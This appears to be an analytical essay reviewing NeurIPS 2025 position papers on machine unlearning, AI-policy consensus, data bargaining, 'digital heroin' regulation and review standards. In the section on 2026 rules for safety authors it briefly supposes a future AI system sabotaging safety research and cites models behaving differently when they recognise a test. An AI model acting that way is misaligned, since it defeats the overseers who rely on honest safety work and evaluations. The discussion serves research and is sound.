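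In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, an extended version of their NeurIPS paper, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue that the term "machine unlearning" confuses the goal of removing the influence of particular training data from a model with the goal of suppressing certain outputs. Achieving one does not guarantee the other, so a company could use unlearning and still fail to do what a law requires.

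The surest way to remove data is to train a new model without it, which is often too expensive. Even then, the model may produce something very similar to the removed data. The developers of CommonCanvas, an image generator, trained it only on images with Creative Commons licences, but it can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse. Those images included people's own photographs of the character, for example from Disney World.

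A company can suppress outputs more cheaply, such as with a filter that blocks pictures of Mickey Mouse. But the information stays in the model, so filtering may not satisfy a law that requires deletion. The company also has to keep some of the information it wants to block, because the filter needs it to recognize Mickey Mouse.

Safety is harder still, because dangerous knowledge is often a combination of harmless facts. A model could work out the formula of a toxic molecule from high-school chemistry, and removing all of high-school chemistry would make it much less useful. Users can also supply the missing information in their prompts. Bogen and colleagues conclude that judges and regulators should ask whether a developer took reasonable steps, not expect perfect results. They want researchers to test each method against the requirements of a specific law.

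They support this with legal analysis and examples, and the distinction between removal and suppression holds up well. The case against unlearning as a safety measure is less complete. Much of it shows that unlearning can't guarantee safety, but a measure can be worthwhile without a guarantee. If unlearning stopped most inexperienced users from getting help with a weapon, a government might reasonably require it alongside other safeguards. Bogen and colleagues accept that unlearning can have limited benefits, but the size of those benefits is an empirical question that a conceptual argument can't settle. The argument also doesn't establish their prediction that the methods are unlikely to improve significantly soon.

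NeurIPS gave the subject some prominence with a half-hour panel on 4 December 2025. The panel covered this paper, a second on the gaps between unlearning and AI regulation, and a third on researchers' use of nude images without consent. The organisers chose to promote these papers, but that does not show that the papers influenced courts or regulators.

### Who should shape the rules?

Disputes like these leave policymakers unsure which technical claims to believe. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) proposes that the conference help establish what experts agree on. He distinguishes this task from producing evidence, which researchers already do a great deal of, and summarising it, as 96 experts did in the International AI Safety Report. He argues that there is no established process for finding consensus, and that NeurIPS is the best candidate to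 lead one because of its reputation and broad attendance.

His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and an elected bureau of scientists selects authors from the nominees. The authors reach agreement by discussion, not by vote. Where they can't agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical probabilities. Governments then edit the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto changes that misrepresent the consensus.

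Bommasani suggests that NeurIPS start with trials that need few resources: a standing working group, a one-year track for papers that try to build consensus, and debates at the conference with surveys of researchers before and after. Two possible subjects are which safety evaluations are good enough for regulators to rely on, and whether laws should single out models by the computing power used to train them. Researchers disagree about both, but evidence could narrow the disagreement.

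He answers the objections that policy is not NeurIPS's business and that AI researchers disagree too much, and responds to the second by pointing out that climate scientists also disagreed strongly and reached consensus only after sustained effort. He also acknowledges the known problem that the IPCC's search for agreement can lead authors to play down extreme possibilities. This matters more for AI, since experts disagree most about the extreme risks. A consensus process might therefore give the least coverage to the dangers that are also missing from the track's 2025 papers.

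The comparison with the IPCC is weakest on authority. Governments help choose the IPCC's experts and approve its summaries, which gives them a reason to accept the results, but none of Bommasani's trials gives governments a role. NeurIPS also depends heavily on funding from AI companies, which have an interest in the rules. Bommasani thinks the conference can manage this as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. That may be optimistic, because a conference can't separate itself from its sponsors as easily as a reviewer with a conflict can step aside. Speed is another problem, since the IPCC has produced six assessment reports in 37 years. After he wrote the paper, the United Nations created a scientific panel on AI, partly inspired by the IPCC, which may fill the gap he describes.

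*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025), by Nicholas Vincent, Matt Prewitt and Hanlin Li, argues that people who produce information, such as researchers, journalists and artists, should negotiate together over its use in AI. The negotiations could also cover the records that people create when they use chatbots. Negotiating together would give these people more bargaining power, because an AI company can easily do without one newspaper's archive but would find it much harder to do without a whole industry's.

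Vincent, Prewitt and Li expect collective bargaining to preserve the incentive to produce new information and to stop a few AI companies from gaining too much power. They therefore ask AI safety advocates to campaign for it and want producers to start forming joint ventures across their industries. But competition law often restricts businesses from setting prices together. Higher data prices could also backfire, because the largest AI companies can afford them and smaller competitors may not be able to. Bargaining could spread power or concentrate it further, depending on terms such as whether small developers pay less.

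## Do the track's rules favour rigour or advocacy?

The 2025 rules left a lot of room for advocacy, and the 2026 rules leave less. In both years, much depended on how strictly reviewers applied that year's rules.

### The worry and the reply

Someone who thinks the track favours advocacy could argue as follows:

1. The 2025 rules rewarded positions that deserved exposure and were likely to start a discussion.
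2. A provocative claim can do both without much support.
3. Once NeurIPS accepts the paper, readers give the claim the standing of peer-reviewed research.
4. The track therefore lends scientific authority to claims that may be poorly supported.

The description of the rules is accurate but incomplete. The seven criteria for 2025 also covered support, relevant literature and opposing views, so a reviewer who applied all of them could reject a provocative paper without evidence. But NeurIPS asked for evidence only "where appropriate", and the chairs turned down some highly rated papers because they seemed unsuitable for a broad discussion. The organisers evidently thought the balance needed to change, because they announced that in 2026 they would put more emphasis on how well authors argue, "not just the likelihood that a position will create discussion".

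The most convincing point is that position papers borrow standing from NeurIPS. ML Anthology, an online index of papers, lists Khraishi, Iglesias and colleagues (2025), *Real-Time Hyper-Personalized Generative AI Should Be Regulated*, with a suggested citation that names the NeurIPS proceedings but not the position track. Critics of a paper are also at a disadvantage. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* that flawed work carries "the imprimatur of peer review" while informal criticism of it does not.

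On the other hand, experiments alone can't settle questions of policy or research priorities. An experiment can measure how many harmless questions a safety filter blocks, but not how many a company should be willing to block to prevent one dangerous answer. Researchers will argue about such things anyway. If no conference reviews their arguments, they will argue on blogs and social media, where, as Schaeffer and colleagues complain, an author's reach can count for more than the validity of the argument. Reviewers can at least catch false statements, missing literature and conclusions that don't follow.

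This is a good reason to have a position track, but it doesn't settle how strict the track should be. Lenient review could be worse than none, because readers would trust a weak argument more in the track than on a blog.

### What the reviewed papers were like

The main evidence comes from the audit by Yang and colleagues, who examined the kinds of position paper that authors and reviewers can see in the 2025 tracks. They collected every paper with a public PDF and at least one complete review, 95 from NeurIPS and 96 from ICML. They used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to classify each paper three times by its main type of claim, and took the majority answer.

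| Type of claim | What the authors mainly do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Reformist | Propose a change to an existing practice | 143 (74.9%) |
| Normative | Propose that the field pursue a new direction | 33 (17.3%) |
| Descriptive | Describe the state of the field | 11 (5.8%) |
| Predictive | Make a testable forecast | 4 (2.1%) |

Gemini also scored how much each paper's thesis depended on empirical material. A purely argumentative paper got 0, a paper that proposed an experiment without running it got 3, and a paper that ran a study central to its thesis got 4. The average was 3.08 and the most common score was 4, so most papers were not purely argumentative.

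Reviewers did not reward them for it, however. The correlation between this score and reviewers' ratings was 0.04, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The 24 papers without any identifiable study, dataset, proposed experiment or benchmark critique had an average rating of 6.51 out of 10, against 6.40 for the 88 papers built on a measurement study. (Yang and colleagues doubled ICML's ratings to put the two conferences on the same scale.)

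The near-zero correlation does not show that reviewers ignored rigour, because a careful philosophical argument would score 0 on this scale and a badly designed experiment could score 4. The score was also unreliable. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same score as Gemini for only half the papers, even though it could see Gemini's answers. Yang and colleagues argue that the correlation is too close to zero for such noise to matter, but random errors in a measure usually pull a correlation towards zero, so the noise could be hiding a modest link. The audit also could not include rejected papers that their authors had withdrawn. Those papers may have had the least support and the lowest ratings, so their absence could hide a link too.

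The labels for type of claim are more reliable, since a human annotator who could not see the models' answers agreed with Gemini on 81% of the papers. But these labels don't separate rigour from advocacy, because Gemini was told to classify any proposal for a specific "institutional change" as reformist. A careful critique of a benchmark and a one-sided call for a new law could both get that label.

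More telling, only one of the 191 papers explicitly stated what observation would refute its thesis, although Gemini could generate one for every paper. Advocates have little reason to volunteer this information. Without a comparison with main-track papers, though, it is unclear whether position papers are unusual in omitting it.

Yang and colleagues worry more about a shortage of papers that open new lines of research than about advocacy. They compare the two tracks with influential work from 2012 to 2022, such as AlexNet, the image-recognition system that helped start the deep learning boom, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which set out five research problems with experiments for each. In their view, such work changed the field by giving other researchers something new to build on or test, while most of the 2025 papers criticised something that already existed.

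The contrast is weaker than it looks. When Yang and colleagues had Gemini classify eight of the influential papers, it put five in categories that were common in the position tracks: three measurement studies, one proposed experiment, and one essay with no empirical material. Yang and colleagues also hand-picked the papers for their success, so the comparison can't show how many unsuccessful papers also offered something new. One of their explanations is that the call for papers left "novelty, rigor, and significance" vague, but NeurIPS didn't adopt those criteria until 2026, after reviewers had judged the audited papers.

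They recommend four changes:

- Authors should say which of the four types of claim they are making.
- Authors should complete a sentence saying what observation or experiment would undermine their central claim.
- Reviewers should use different criteria for proposals of a new direction and for critiques of existing practice.
- The call for papers should explicitly invite work that sets a new direction, especially if it comes with something others can use or test.

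The sentence about what would undermine the claim would do the most to discourage one-sided advocacy, and it would take serious authors almost no effort to write. It works less well for value judgments, since no observation can refute the view that privacy matters more than convenience. But most policy papers also depend on factual claims, and authors could say what would change their minds about those.

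### A hard case: "digital heroin"

Khraishi and colleagues argue that governments should regulate AI that generates media in real time for each user, before it becomes "digital heroin". They want oversight similar to the controls on addictive substances, particularly for minors. Social media companies currently choose from videos that people have uploaded. With fast enough generation, a company could make a clip for one viewer, observe the reaction and adjust the next clip within seconds. A company that earns more when people watch longer would have a reason to make the clips as compulsive as possible.

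Brunelle (2025), who attended the talk, gives more detail in a set of notes titled *NeurIPS 2025*. A service whose main function is to maximise engagement would be labelled a "Designated Addictive System". The company behind it would have to submit a safety case before launch and undergo regular public audits afterwards. Possible safeguards include turning off autoplay and infinite scroll, enforcing breaks, limiting children's access and linking penalties to revenue.

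In their abstract, Khraishi and colleagues cite clinical observations of social media addiction and neuroscience research on dopamine, but this evidence concerns media that already exist. A reader has to accept three further claims to conclude that real-time generated media should be subject to drug-style controls.

One claim is that today's feeds cause compulsive use. Some evidence supports this, but it is weaker than the word "heroin" suggests. A University of Bayreuth review of 42 studies of short videos repeatedly found addiction-like patterns, along with anxiety and attention problems, but its lead author, Marlene Ebster, told the broadcaster DW that there was not enough evidence to conclude that the platforms cause "extreme dopamine effects".

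Another is that generated videos would be much more compulsive to watch than videos chosen from a library. This is what Khraishi and colleagues add most to the debate, and it is also the point on which direct evidence is hardest to find. A platform with a huge library may already have a nearly ideal clip for most viewers, so generation would add little. Evidence about other AI products helps only a little. *Generative AI regulation can learn from social media regulation* (2024) concludes that, for regulators, the two technologies differ mostly in degree, but similar regulatory problems don't imply similar effects on users. In Claims Journal's *If AI Is Addictive, Where Does The Responsibility Lie* (2026), a researcher reports strong evidence that generative AI has addictive properties, while acknowledging that the science is unsettled, but the article's examples are mainly about chatbot companions,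 not video feeds.

The last claim is that the harm would resemble that of addictive drugs closely enough to justify similar controls. Heroin can cause physical dependence and fatal overdoses. Research on scrolling habits doesn't establish any comparable harm.

Suppose a reader gives these claims probabilities of 80%, 50% and 30%, each assuming the earlier ones are true. The chance that real-time generation would make compulsive use much worse is then 40% (0.8 × 0.5), but the chance that the harm would also be drug-like is only 12% (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3). These numbers are invented to illustrate that the proposals need different amounts of evidence. A 40% chance might well justify turning off autoplay for children. Requiring approval before launch is a heavier burden and needs a stronger case. According to Brunelle, the speaker also compared the proposals to seat belts and the UK sugar tax. These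 are better models for the lighter measures because neither depends on showing that something is as harmful as heroin.

Acceptance was reasonable by the 2025 criteria. The title states a clear position, the subject matters, and the paper was almost certain to start a discussion. Reviewers could find the evidence adequate for a warning about what might happen. The metaphor was not new, since an earlier opinion piece in Newsweek had already called social media "digital heroin" and predicted that AI would be "fentanyl", but the 2025 rules did not require novelty. More attention to the subject also seems to have been warranted, since *Brainrot* (2026) still describes addiction as an overlooked risk of AI and notes that most proposals to curb social media addiction don't cover AI services. Even so, the case gives critics of the rules some support, because the most memorable part of the argument,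 the heroin comparison, is also the least supported.

The 2026 criteria would make this paper harder to accept, though not impossible. The focus on real-time generation and the proposed label might be novel enough, and claims about faster generation and better personalisation can rest on technical research. The main difficulty is the abstract, where Khraishi and colleagues first say that real-time AI "has the potential" to become addictive, then that, combined with incentives to maximise engagement, it "will fuel unprecedented compulsive consumption patterns". A strict reviewer would ask them to justify "will" or replace it with "could", and under the 2026 rules they could have discussed this with the reviewer before the decision.

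They could also have said what would prove them wrong, such as a trial showing that people use a real-time generated feed no more compulsively than an ordinary one. The speaker called for a benchmark of addiction risk, which would help researchers run such a trial.

### A second case: innovation and fundamental rights

In the NeurIPS programme, the digital heroin paper shares its session, *Oral 3C Position Paper Orals*, with a broader defence of regulation. In *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) reject the idea that regulation and innovation are opposites and present the European Union's AI Act as a model. They stress that regulation should start early, because a technology is hardest to change once people have seen its harms and come to depend on it.

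The paper partly settles the question in its title by definition. It treats "innovation" as synonymous with "responsible innovation", so a system that systematically violates rights can't count as innovation. That definition doesn't address the fear that regulation will slow down innovation in the ordinary sense of new technology.

Eguiluz and colleagues' historical examples are stronger evidence that regulation improves safety than that it promotes innovation. In 1959, airline passengers in the United States and Canada faced a 1-in-25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure. The chance in the US and EU is now about 1 in 29 million. Regulation surely contributed, but so did better engines, navigation and training, and the figures don't show whether stricter rules led to more new aircraft or fewer. Their evidence on innovation includes the claim that the EU's data protection law, the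 GDPR, catalysed privacy techniques such as differential privacy. But researchers introduced differential privacy in 2006, ten years before the EU adopted the GDPR, so the law can at most have encouraged further work on it and wider use.

Eguiluz and colleagues also mistakenly write that a 2020 court ruling against SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, ultimately led to the government's resignation. The government resigned in January 2021 over a separate scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The paper's argument doesn't depend on this detail, but readers expect peer review to catch such errors.

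Eguiluz and colleagues include a section on alternative views, where they cite critics who say that regulation may reduce competitiveness or come too early. They mainly reply that a lack of good regulation has already caused serious harm. Both claims could be true, so the main objection is left largely unanswered, even though the section meets the formal expectation that authors describe and answer opponents. Making such sections compulsory would therefore not be enough to make authors engage with the other side.

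Under the 2025 rules, a reviewer could accept the paper for its timely subject and wide range of legal sources, although its title is a question and the rules called for one that states the position. In 2026, a reviewer would have better grounds to object to its definition and historical evidence.

### What the 2026 rules ask of safety authors

In its 2026 call, NeurIPS said it would judge position papers on novelty, rigour and significance, like papers in its other tracks. A significant paper must now make a novel and rigorous contribution to a debate that is, or should be, of current interest to at least part of the NeurIPS community. Authors may support their positions with reasoning, experiments or existing literature, and may use methods from other disciplines. But they must ground claims about machine learning systems in appropriate technical research, and urgency doesn't excuse a weak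 argument.

That last rule matters for AI safety, where authors often argue that the stakes are too high to wait for conclusive evidence. This can be a good reason for a government to act, but it isn't evidence that the danger is likely, and under the 2026 rules authors can't use it in place of such evidence.

Authors can write rigorously about future AI systems despite having no direct evidence about them. Suppose a team argues that developers should not let AI systems carry out safety research without human checks, because a future system might sabotage it. The team could cite experiments in which current models behave differently when they recognise a test. It could then state and defend its assumption that more capable models will be better at this, and make its conclusion conditional on that assumption. Finally, it could say what would weaken the case, such as a method for detecting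 sabotage that stays reliable as models improve. Reviewers could assess each of these steps before anyone has built such a system.

Some reviewers may still take "appropriate technical research" to mean direct measurement. If so, the rule would exclude warnings until the danger had arrived, when, as Eguiluz and colleagues point out, a technology is hardest to change. Applying the rule only to pessimists would also be unfair, because the claim that future systems will be safe is also a prediction. A sensible compromise is to require less evidence for publishing a warning than for passing a law, since a mistaken paper usually does less damage than a mistaken law.

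The novelty requirement makes it harder to publish the same campaign message every year. But it can also keep out familiar arguments that are correct and still neglected, and it may encourage authors to choose a surprising position over a well-supported one.

NeurIPS still encourages authors to answer their opponents but does not require it, and this is the clearest gap in its rules. An advocate can mislead readers without saying anything false by leaving out the best objection. Reviewers can treat the omission as poor argument, but only if they know the objection, and they are least likely to know it when the paper draws on law or political science.

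### Correcting mistakes after publication

Reviewers will miss some errors under any rules. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore propose that machine learning conferences open a "Refutations and Critiques" track for papers that challenge published work. Unlike journals, the large conferences generally have no editors who can retract a paper or attach a correction, so its authors decide whether to correct or withdraw it.

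They give several examples from technical research. One of ICML's outstanding papers of 2022 presented a technique for training accurate models while protecting privacy. Other researchers replied that the technique protected privacy no better than a naive method, and that one assumption in the paper's proof was stronger than the result. Even a reviewed critique may get little attention. One in the online journal Distill has received only 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised.

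Reviewers in the new track would ask whether a critique was correct, addressed a substantive problem, helped improve the scientific record and concerned influential work. The original authors could respond, and the conference would link the two papers. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that they rely partly on anecdotes and personal experience, because there is little peer-reviewed evidence about critiques after publication.

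The main objection to such a track is that it could reward hostility. Researchers might attack rivals over minor points, and a mistaken refutation could discredit sound work. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a case in which critics of a defence against adversarial attacks had to revise their claims after finding errors in their own experiments. They argue that strict criteria and a right of reply would limit these risks. Those safeguards should help, but they need expert reviewers and extra rounds of discussion, and Schaeffer and colleagues say that conferences are short of qualified reviewers.

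For position papers, the track would help most with factual claims at the centre of an argument. If a trial found that real-time generated feeds were no more compulsive than ordinary ones, the researchers could publish it as a challenge to the digital heroin paper. The mistake about the Dutch government would probably be too small to qualify, because Schaeffer and colleagues want reviewers to reject critiques of minor details. A correction notice would suit that mistake better. Critics can also submit a reply to a later position track, but under the 2026 rules the reply would have to be novel as well as right.
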